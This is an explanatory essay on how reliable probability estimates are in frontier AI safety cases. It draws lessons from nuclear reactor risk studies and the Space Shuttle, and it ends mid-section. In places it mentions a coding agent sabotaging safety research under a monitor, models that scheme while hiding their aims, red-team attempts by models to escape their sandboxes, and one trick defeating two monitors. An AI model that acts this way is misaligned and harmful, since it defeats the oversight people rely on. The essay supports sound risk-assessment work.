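# The reliability of probability estimates in AI safety cases

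## What a safety case is and what a probability in it claims

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence write safety cases before large decisions, such as whether to build or license a system. More recently, researchers, governments and AI developers have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available.

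The developer of such a model has to address two broad sources of catastrophe, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system's help, for instance an attack with a biological weapon. Misalignment is when a model acts, other than by mistake, on aims or reasoning that its developer would reject. For either source, the developer may estimate the probability of catastrophe and argue that it is low enough. Whether anyone should believe the estimate depends on how the developer made it, but readers first need to know what it is a probability of.

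Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show safety by following specific design rules. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to assess their systems comprehensively. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, and a board or regulator then decides. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners think they do, but critics reply that an adequate safety case is so hard to write and review that the document can create false assurance.

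AI developers are only beginning to write safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. The company has since reported, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it has introduced safety cases as a process.

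### Objective, argument, evidence, scope

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is the standard the system has to meet. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence supports those claims, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. Two short, invented examples follow.

| | Misuse: a public chatbot | Misalignment: a coding agent inside the developer's company |
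|---|---|---|
| Objective | The chatbot will not enable an attack that kills 1,000 or more people | The agent will not sabotage the company's safety research |
| Argument | The model knows too little biology and chemistry to help an attacker | If the agent attempts sabotage, a monitor will catch it in time |
| Evidence | Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge; reports from outside experts who tried to extract help | Trials in which testers tell the agent to attempt sabotage and count how often the monitor misses it |
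| Scope | Access through the developer's servers, for one year, with no further training | Use by employees only, without internet access, under the present monitor |

The chatbot case rests on the inability argument that the model is safe because it cannot do what the harm would require. The agent case rests on the control argument that outside measures would stop the model even if it tried to do harm. A developer can also argue that a model reliably does no harm even though it could (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified its safety (deference). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes the word "defensible" in its definition of a safety case, which is useful because the value of any of these arguments depends on how well it withstands criticism from a hostile reader.

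Evidence for a control argument can come from deliberate attacks on the safeguards. OpenAI reports using teams of its strongest models to try to escape their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it trains and tests them, and reach the live internet. It adopted its present defences after a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, which led it to conclude that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

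Scope matters more for AI than for a reactor, because people keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable. In the worked example by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use a model of one trillion parameters. The developer allows in advance for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once the model's gains exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case, and any probability in the old one no longer applies.

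### Four readings of "0.1%"

Suppose a developer offers a chemistry assistant to the public for one year. The catastrophe is a chemical attack that kills 1,000 people in a city of one million and that the attackers could not have carried out without the assistant. The safety case includes the figure "0.1%".

The probability might be a frequency, such as the assistant's filter letting through one of every 1,000 forbidden requests. Testers can check this by sending forbidden requests and counting how many get through, as long as their requests resemble the ones that real attackers would send. If users make 20,000 forbidden requests over the year, about 20 will get a dangerous answer. This doesn't tell us how many people will die as a result, since most people who get such an answer will never manage to build anything with it.

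The probability might instead be a degree of belief, meaning that the developer thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the attack will happen this year. This year happens only once, so there are no repeated cases to count. If the year ends without an attack, that is consistent with a probability of 0.1%, but also with 0.0001%, and it would not be very surprising even at 20%.

The 0.1% may instead be the safety team's probability that its own argument is unsound, meaning that a premise is false or a step does not follow. Even if the argument is unsound, the city may come to no harm, because the attackers may fail for a reason the team never considered. But the team would no longer have grounds for whatever probability of attack it had calculated.

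Lastly, 0.1% might express an expected harm, which is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. An expected loss of 0.1% of the city's people is 1,000 deaths on average. A certain attack that kills 1,000 people has that average, and so does a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills the entire million. Compare this with the degree of belief above. A 0.1% chance of an attack with 1,000 deaths comes to

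$$0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1$$

expected death, a thousand times less than the loss just described under the same percentage.

Converting one of these readings into another requires further estimates, which are often the weak part. To turn the filter's failure rate into a probability of attack, the developer has to estimate what people do with the 20 dangerous answers. If one such answer in 10,000 leads to a successful attack, the probability of an attack is about $20 \times 0.0001 = 0.002$, or 0.2%. However carefully testers measure the filter, this result still depends on the "one in 10,000" figure, about which the filter tests give no information.

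A single safety case can properly contain several of these numbers. In the worked example by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the system's probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below $10^{-7}$ (one in ten million) per year. The developer must also explain how confident it is that each claim is true and that it has met the objective. If the developer is 99.9% sure that it has met the objective, the remaining 0.1% of doubt is ten thousand times the $10^{-7}$ limit. Argument error (the possibility that the reasoning behind a calculated probability is wrong) can therefore easily matter more than the calculation.

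### Per query, per model, per year, per company

A frequency also needs a denominator. Let $p$ be the probability that any one query sets off a catastrophe, and let $N$ be the number of queries in a year. If the queries are independent and equally dangerous, the probability of at least one catastrophe in the year is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N \approx Np,$$

where the approximation holds as long as $Np$ is small.

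Take the limit of $10^{-7}$ per year and a model that answers one billion queries a day, or $3.65 \times 10^{11}$ a year. To stay within the limit, the developer needs

$$p \le \frac{10^{-7}}{3.65\times 10^{11}} \approx 2.7\times 10^{-19}$$

per query. That is fewer than three chances in ten billion billion. Going the other way, a failure rate of one in a billion queries sounds superb, and for this model it means one failure a day on average.

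The formula suits a filter that occasionally lets a bad request through, but not some kinds of misalignment. Suppose the developer assigns a 0.1% probability to training having produced a scheming model, one that pursues unwanted aims while hiding them. Multiplying 0.1% by a billion queries would be meaningless, because they all go to the same model, which either schemes or doesn't. It makes more sense to state the probability per model. The developer would then need to estimate separately how often a scheming model would act and how likely anyone would be to stop it.

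Total risk can also exceed a limit set per model or per company. If fifteen developers each run ten models, and every model is exactly at a limit of $10^{-7}$ per year, the probability that at least one of the 150 causes a catastrophe in a given year can be as high as $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, about one in 67,000. This sum is an upper bound even if the models share flaws and tend to fail together. Each developer could still truthfully report that all its models were within the limit.

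Many developers instead report *marginal* risk, the difference a model makes relative to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers do not agree on the baseline. Some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulation makes a similar comparison when it requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. But when the baseline moves up with each release, the absolute risk can rise too. If every new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, ten releases add one percentage point, even though no one reported an increase of more than 0.1 points for any release.

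### Risk thresholds and "as low as reasonably practicable"

A risk threshold is the level of probability or expected harm above which a risk counts as unacceptable. Older industries state their thresholds as numbers with units. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. For British nuclear plants, they report that a risk of death is "unacceptable" above $10^{-4}$ per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below $10^{-6}$.

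Under the two British figures, a risk above $10^{-4}$ per plant-year is intolerable, and an operator whose risk is below $10^{-6}$ need do no more. Between them, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle of British safety law usually shortened to ALARP. An operator whose estimate is $10^{-5}$ must therefore still adopt every reasonable safeguard that remains.

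With this arrangement, the estimate doesn't need to be as precise. An operator whose estimate falls in the middle of the gap has the same duties even if it is wrong by a factor of three. But the arrangement doesn't help when the estimate is very uncertain. If a figure of $10^{-5}$ could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$, and the operator can't tell which of the three regions the plant is in. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe may well be that uncertain.

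Few numerical thresholds exist for AI. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, offer the figure of $10^{-7}$ per year for an event with 1,000 or more deaths, but only as an illustration of what an objective could look like. They expect early safety cases to use broad verbal objectives, or stand-ins for risk, and think developers should move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

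The usual substitute is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. This preference is understandable because capabilities are much easier to test than catastrophes. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold mostly captures whether a harm is possible, and often omits the circumstances that make it likely, such as who the attackers are and what other resources they have. Two models with identical test scores pose different risks if only vetted laboratories can use one and anybody can download the other.

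### What OpenAI and the European Union ask for

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The company writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three groups of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It describes its approach to a fourth group, harmful manipulation of people, as still at an early stage.

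Under the framework, severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The sections about risk set no numerical limit on probability. OpenAI instead sorts models into tiers by what they can do. In the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and in the third, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed into a new tier, and considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards. As a precaution, it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. Its older *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025 also sets a verbal standard, under which OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" capability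 level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

The size of the event matters when comparing such documents. An event with more than 50 deaths is at least as probable as one with 1,000 or more, because any event that kills 1,000 people also kills more than 50. A developer could meet the limit in the Buhl example and still have a much higher probability of severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

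The EU Code, which covers similar topics, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The relevant part of the Code, which the institute reproduces as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, concerns models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

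Under Measure 3.4 of the chapter, a company that signs must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. It must use methods at least as good as the state of the art, and take account of what it has learned from testing the model and from incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the estimate as the product of earlier steps, in which companies model how a harm might unfold and use the result to design their tests. The estimate can be in words or numbers. The drafters' examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

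Measure 4.1 then deals with acceptance. The company defines measurable tiers, which must refer to the model's capabilities and may also incorporate estimates of risk, and it has to justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has made it so. The company chooses its own criteria, and neither measure sets a maximum probability. So a European regulator may receive "unlikely" from one company and "0.1%" from another for the same risk, and would have no way of telling from those words alone which company thinks its model is more dangerous. (Anthropic, another large developer, also grades risk in words in its reports on misalignment.)

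There is a serious argument for allowing safety cases to express likelihood in words. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, and a company that must produce a percentage will produce one even if it has no basis for it. A verbal grade avoids that danger but is nearly impossible to prove wrong, because "unlikely" is compatible with a catastrophe next year and with none for a century.

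The Code makes some allowance for bad estimates by requiring companies to apply their criteria with a safety margin. The margin should take into account improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, safeguards that people get around, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Ziosi and colleagues point out that the relevant historical data do not exist for loss of control over an AI system. But engineers in older industries have been calculating the probabilities of rare disasters for half a century, and some of those disasters have since happened.

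## Nuclear reactors: the 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the accidents that followed

In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its document number, WASH-1400. The study estimated that the core of an American power reactor would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took 60 people three years. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment, a method that calculates how often a system will fail badly by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that lead to it.

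The team had to calculate the core-melt rate because there was too little operating experience to measure it. Reactors of the kind it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 67 per reactor-year, since reactors with that rate would still run for 200 reactor-years without a core melt about one time in 20. The team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was about 300 times lower, and the difference depended on its model and its data about parts.

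### Earlier estimates

Regulators already knew that such calculations could be very unreliable. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts several attempts by the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until 1975. In 1957, the commission polled experts and estimated the probability of the worst accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the 1960s, a contractor with very little operating data could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. Another analysis gave results between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$. The commission's staff judged the estimates useless.

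In an emergency, operators stop a reactor with a "scram", a rapid insertion of control rods that absorb neutrons. General Electric, which built reactors, claimed that the odds of a routine disturbance followed by a failed scram were below 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put the odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Even the lowest of these estimates was at least 40 billion times higher than General Electric's. Stephen Hanauer, the government adviser who later planned the study with Rasmussen, complained to his superiors about "fake probabilities".

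### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a core can melt if cooling fails for long enough. Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram to work out how that might happen.

An event tree starts with a problem, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows it forward in time. The tree branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works, and every path ends with the core either intact or melted. A fault tree starts with one safeguard's failure and works backward to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. An "or" joins causes when any one is enough, and an "and" joins them when all are needed.

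Consider an invented plant in which a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two identical pumps stand ready to replace the lost water, and either one can save the core. The fault tree for a pump has three causes joined by "or". In every 1,000 demands, the motor fails to start 4 times, a valve sticks 5 times, and once a technician has left the pump disconnected. Adding these up gives 10 failures in 1,000, or one in 100. If the two pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is

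$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by the frequency of burst pipes gives one core melt in 10 million reactor-years.

Now suppose that one technician services both pumps on the same day, and that whenever he forgets to reconnect one he forgets the other too. Each pump still fails once in 100 demands. But the probability that both fail is now about

$$0.001 + (0.009 \times 0.009) \approx 0.0011,$$

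which is about 1 in 900, and the core melts eleven times as often as before. Testing one pump at a time would never reveal this. Adding a third pump would hardly help either, because the technician would leave that one disconnected as well.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one event that disables several safeguards that the analyst had assumed would fail independently. An AI developer that runs two monitors built on the same model has the same problem if one trick gets past both.

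Rasmussen's team did the calculation for two real plants, one of each main American type. Its event trees contained thousands of accident paths. For the fault trees, the team used records of failed pumps, pipes and valves, estimates of how often operators and maintenance workers make mistakes, and engineers' judgement where records were lacking. It estimated the combined probability of the paths that ended in a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of about a factor of 5 in either direction, or a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. For the 100 reactors that the team expected to be running by about 1980, the central estimate implied an average of one core melt every 200 years.

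### Reactors and meteorites

The team expected a typical core melt to kill nobody outside the plant. A core melt would cause a disaster only if it also released a lot of radioactivity, in bad weather, with many people nearby. Allowing for these conditions, the team estimated that 100 reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident killing 1,000 or more people. In the executive summary, the team wrote that a meteor was equally likely to strike an American population centre and kill 1,000 people.

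The comparison covers only deaths soon after the accident. The team left out later cancers because it had no matching figures for fires, dam failures and similar events, but it estimated those cancers elsewhere in the same summary. An accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year would cause about 170 additional cancers a year at first. Most of the cancers would be spread over a few decades, and the total could easily exceed 1,000. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the chance of the meteor strike.

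The Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced the Reactor Safety Study to the press in 1975 as "a soundly based and impressive work". In a later history of the episode, the commission wrote that the study team had presented its low probabilities with an assurance that "belied" the uncertainty in them.

### What the Lewis review found

After complaints from critics and from Congressman Morris Udall, the commission asked seven experts led by Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, to examine the study. The group included both critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the true uncertainty was larger than a factor of 5 and called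 the error bounds "greatly understated", but they didn't offer replacement bounds.

Their harshest example concerns three neighbouring control rods. The study's figures imply that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is $10^{-12}$. If instead one failure in every 100 takes the other two rods with it, the probability is $10^{-6}$. Rasmussen's team treated these as a lower and an upper bound and took their geometric mean:

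$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}.$$

The ordinary average of the same two numbers is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 500 times higher. So the answer depended almost entirely on which average the team chose, and nothing known about control rods favoured one over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They thought the team should have given a range and carried it through the rest of the calculation.

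The estimate for the whole shutdown system was probably off by much less than a factor of 500. Operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany had found its shutdown system out of order during a test. The reviewers counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience and derived a failure probability of about $6 \times 10^{-5}$ per demand, four to five times the study's figure, although their result is based on a single event.

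Lewis and colleagues also doubted that the trees included every important accident. Rasmussen's team had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents, yet in March 1975, seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves, and the only pump still supplying water was intended for another purpose. Workers repaired the valves in time.

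The team did analyse the fire in an appendix. It treated the time when the last four valves failed as random, and its formula gave a 63% chance that they would have failed earlier than they did. But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they failed because it was empty. Lewis and colleagues observed that the same formula would give a car that had gone 250 miles on one full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

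But Browns Ferry also shows how the calculation could be too pessimistic. The operators improvised, and the trees gave little credit for that. The team also repeatedly chose cautious values where it was unsure, as regulators usually do. The reviewers could not weigh this caution against the accidents and common causes of failure that the study had left out.

Industry analysts thought the study's caution had probably led it to overstate the risk. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, analysts at the consultancy Science Applications argued that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than 4. Even these analysts thought the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

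Wider error bars can also raise the number of accidents a regulator should expect. Lewis and colleagues noted that the study reported medians, which some readers had mistaken for averages. Suppose 1 in 20,000 is the median of a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve) and a factor of 5 either way covers 90% of it. The average rate is then about 1 in 12,000. If the factor grows to 50 and the median stays the same, the average becomes about 1 in 1,200, because the distribution now includes some very high rates. A team that understates its uncertainty can therefore understate the risk, even if its median is right.

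### January to March 1979

On 18 January 1979, the commission accepted the review's findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report called the withdrawal a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy. However, the commission told its staff to keep using risk assessment to compare designs and accident paths where the data allowed, but not to make the study's probabilities the main basis of any regulatory decision.

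Ten weeks later, on 28 March, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A routine fault in the water supply had caused the reactor to shut down. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators did not realise this and cut back the emergency cooling.

Rasmussen's team had concluded that routine disturbances, small leaks and human error, which combined at Three Mile Island, contributed substantially to the risk. At the time, much regulatory effort went into sudden, large losses of coolant. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission had not properly reflected the team's finding in its research or its rules. Wellock calls the study prophetic about the weaknesses behind the accident and writes that the study's credibility recovered.

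The accident is much weaker evidence about the study's total probability of a core melt. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. If that had grown to 400 by March 1979, the study's central estimate implied a 2% chance of a melt by then, and the top of its range implied about 10%. One early accident counts somewhat against the estimate, but it could have been bad luck.

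Near misses offer more data. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry's safety record, describes one study of them in its blog post *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. The study, which the commission published in 1982, screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. It identified 169 precursors, events that could have led to severe core damage if more had gone wrong, and rated 52 of them as significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. An analyst can learn much more from 169 precursors than from one meltdown, but still has to estimate how close each one came to severe core damage, which again requires a model of what might have failed next.

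### Fukushima as one event or three

By 2011, the record was much longer. An accident had destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power for cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down within days.

Take 14,000 reactor-years as a round figure for all the world's power reactors up to that point. At 1 in 20,000, one would expect 0.7 core melts. The actual number depends on how one counts Fukushima:

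| | Fukushima counted once | Fukushima counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts, with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | 3 | 5 |
| Observed rate per reactor-year | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Probability of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 and melts are independent | 3% | 0.08% |

The study's range goes up to 1 in 4,000. The observed rate is just below that limit if Fukushima counts as one accident and above it if Fukushima counts as three.

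Both counts are legitimate, for different purposes. The 0.08% overstates the evidence against the study, because one tsunami caused all three melts, so they were far from independent. Counting them as one is fairer for testing the estimate. But predicting how many reactors will melt, or how much radioactive material will escape, requires counting all three. A rate per reactor-year multiplied by the number of reactor-years is supposed to give the number of melted reactors, whether or not they melt together. An analyst who models one reactor at a time can get that number right and still badly underestimate the chance of losing several at once.

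The comparison is rough for other reasons too. Rasmussen's team studied two American water-cooled plants, and Chernobyl was a very different design. Excluding it lowers the number of melts, but it also means excluding the other reactors of different designs, which lowers the number of reactor-years. On the other hand, the table omits smaller fuel melts at several early reactors. The team also declined to apply its figure to the year 2000 because it expected later reactors to be safer.

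Taken at face value, the record suggests a rate four to seven times the study's central estimate. The estimate was still respectable for an accident that no commercial reactor of this type had yet suffered, and far more accurate than General Electric's figure of one in 400 trillion. The industry's correction was less accurate than the study. If the study's figure had been 12 times too high, one would have expected fewer than 0.1 melts in the same period.

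### Ranking weaknesses without trusting the total

Critics have continued to object to the trees' assumptions. In *Failing the Grade* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that plant risk assessments treat every plant as complying with safety requirements, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year. The assessments also assume that designs have no defects, that ageing does no damage, and that workers make fewer mistakes than they actually do. They assume that reactor vessels never fail, although brittle metal in the vessel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. All of these assumptions lower the calculated accident frequency, so their errors can't be expected to cancel out.

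The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee replied that it would be "a disservice to the nation" to ignore the benefits of the method. It also pointed out that the report's author had to work from summaries, without access to the full assessments, and urged the commission to make access easier. This was partly a concession to the critics, since Lewis and colleagues had already called the original study "inscrutable" and blamed this for much of the difficulty in reviewing it.

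Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's reviewers, went further than his colleagues in 1978. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the probability of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. If he was right, a calculation could never do what people most wanted from it in 1975, which was to justify confidence in a probability of 1 in 20,000 after only a few hundred safe reactor-years.

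Even if the total is wrong, defenders can still want the calculation because its ranking of weaknesses may be right. In one of the two reactors Rasmussen studied, the largest contributor to the probability of a core melt was a problem with a check valve, which stops water from flowing backward. By 1978, the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it. This made them safer whether the true melt rate was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

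Rankings can also be wrong, though. If an analyst underestimates every part's failure rate by a factor of 3, the estimated probability will be 3 times too low for a path that needs one failure and 81 times too low for a path that needs four, which can put the paths in the wrong order. An analyst who misses a common cause may rank a serious accident last, and an accident that nobody thought of will not be on the list.

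Analysts have since found some of the accidents that the 1975 study missed. NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later study of five plants, lists failures that engineers did not recognise well in 1975, including failed seals on coolant pumps and dependencies between systems. It also advises caution about any calculated core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because of remaining uncertainties. Buhl and colleagues illustrate an AI safety case with a limit a hundred times lower, one in 10 million per year. AI developers have no failure records comparable to the reactor industry's.

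The commission now describes its approach as "risk-informed", meaning that the calculated risk contributes to a decision but does not settle it. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (Drouin, Parry and colleagues, 2009) explains how to deal with the uncertainty in calculated risks when making such decisions. The commission also grades the violations its inspectors find as green, white, yellow or red, by their importance to safety. British regulators rely more on the absolute number, which they compare with their limits of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ per plant-year.

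## The Space Shuttle: estimates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 for the same vehicle

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle near 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

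### Where the two figures came from

The higher estimates drew on experience with similar machinery. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 24. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. He thought NASA might get below 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. These rates are for a single rocket, and each Shuttle had two.

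The engineers disagreed among themselves. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the liquid-fuel main engines, estimated the engines' probability of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. Allowing for repairs, he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds per flight, that is 1 in 500 per engine per flight. Without allowing for repairs, three failures in 125,000 seconds gives 1 in 83.

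The managers' figure came instead from a safety analysis for Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe to Jupiter that NASA planned to launch on a Shuttle. NASA needed the analysis to get White House approval for the launch. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes how staff at the Johnson Space Center went through worksheets of possible failures in 1985 and gave each a verbal grade. They graded a fracture in a booster's casing or joints "remote", which a separate table then converted into 1 in 100,000.

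Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional committee that he put the risk at 1 in 100,000, and added, "that is our design objective". When asked how NASA had arrived at the number, he said it came from engineering judgement in reviewing the design, because NASA didn't feel it had a statistical database.

NASA needed the Shuttle to be very safe. In 1969, its planners had wanted passengers to be as safe as on a commercial jet, and in the early 1970s the White House budget office and Congress doubted that the program was worth paying for. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director, told IEEE Spectrum that some people there "began to confuse desire with reality" and set the risk at whatever they thought acceptable. A designer can use a target of 1 in 100,000 to work out how much margin to build in. But NASA would have had the same target if the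 boosters had been twice as good or ten times worse, so the target is not evidence about the boosters. Similarly, the limit of $10^{-7}$ per year in the AI safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched is not evidence about an AI system, because a developer can adopt it before training anything.

Managers also claimed a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure for the main engines, and the Johnson staff had given the same figure for a fracture in a booster. The whole Shuttle can't be as safe as one of its parts unless every other part is perfect. Before Challenger, NASA's list of critical items had 2,369 entries. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the vehicle on a given flight, independently of the others, the chance of losing the vehicle would be about 1 in 43 per flight.

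### Apollo and the studies before Challenger

NASA had tried probabilistic risk assessment in the 1960s, when it hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely. The answer was "less than 5 percent". According to Haggai Cohen, then NASA's deputy chief engineer, the agency's administrator thought the numbers "could do irreparable harm" if they became public and disbanded the effort.

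The estimate was indeed far too pessimistic. Apollo made seven attempts at a landing and succeeded in six. If each had had a 5% chance, six or more successes would have been a one-in-ten-million event. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, attribute the error to analysts who entered deliberately cautious failure rates instead of their best estimates. Caution of this kind multiplies. Take an invented spacecraft with 60 systems that must all work, each 99.9% reliable. The mission succeeds 94% of the time. An analyst who enters 95% for each system, to be on the safe side, gets

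$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046,$$

or less than 5%.

NASA gave up the method instead of correcting the inputs. For the Shuttle, engineers listed the failures that could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle and ranked them by severity, without estimating how likely the whole vehicle was to fail. Since NASA didn't plan to calculate probabilities, it didn't collect much of the data needed to do so. For example, it kept no running-time meters on the Shuttle's components.

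Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, considers this decision the fundamental cause of the accident. That seems too simple, because the Galileo launch forced NASA to commission risk studies anyway, and the first of them had good data. Between 1979 and 1982, analysts at the J. H. Wiggins Company found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at rates between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 launches. The committee overseeing their contract objected that some of these motors were 10 to 20 years old, and "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 for each Shuttle booster. It then added a value of 1 in 10,000, citing improvements made so that the boosters could carry people. These values were 17 to 290 times lower than the observed rates, and the committee had no measurements to justify either one.

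In 1983, Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier reviewed this work for the Air Force. They complained that the risk levels in the Wiggins study had been set "apparently per sponsor direction". They reanalysed the launch record and estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 per booster. Weatherwax's estimate for the whole Shuttle was 1 in 35. NASA therefore had access to a realistic number three years before Challenger. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, NASA required analysts in these early studies to treat its experts' opinions as data, and the experts gave 1 in 100,000 for a booster without formally analysing the system.

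### Two losses in 135 flights

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. A second vehicle, Columbia, broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003 with seven people aboard. The table gives the probability of at least two losses in those flights under several of the estimates, assuming that every flight has the same risk and that flights are independent.

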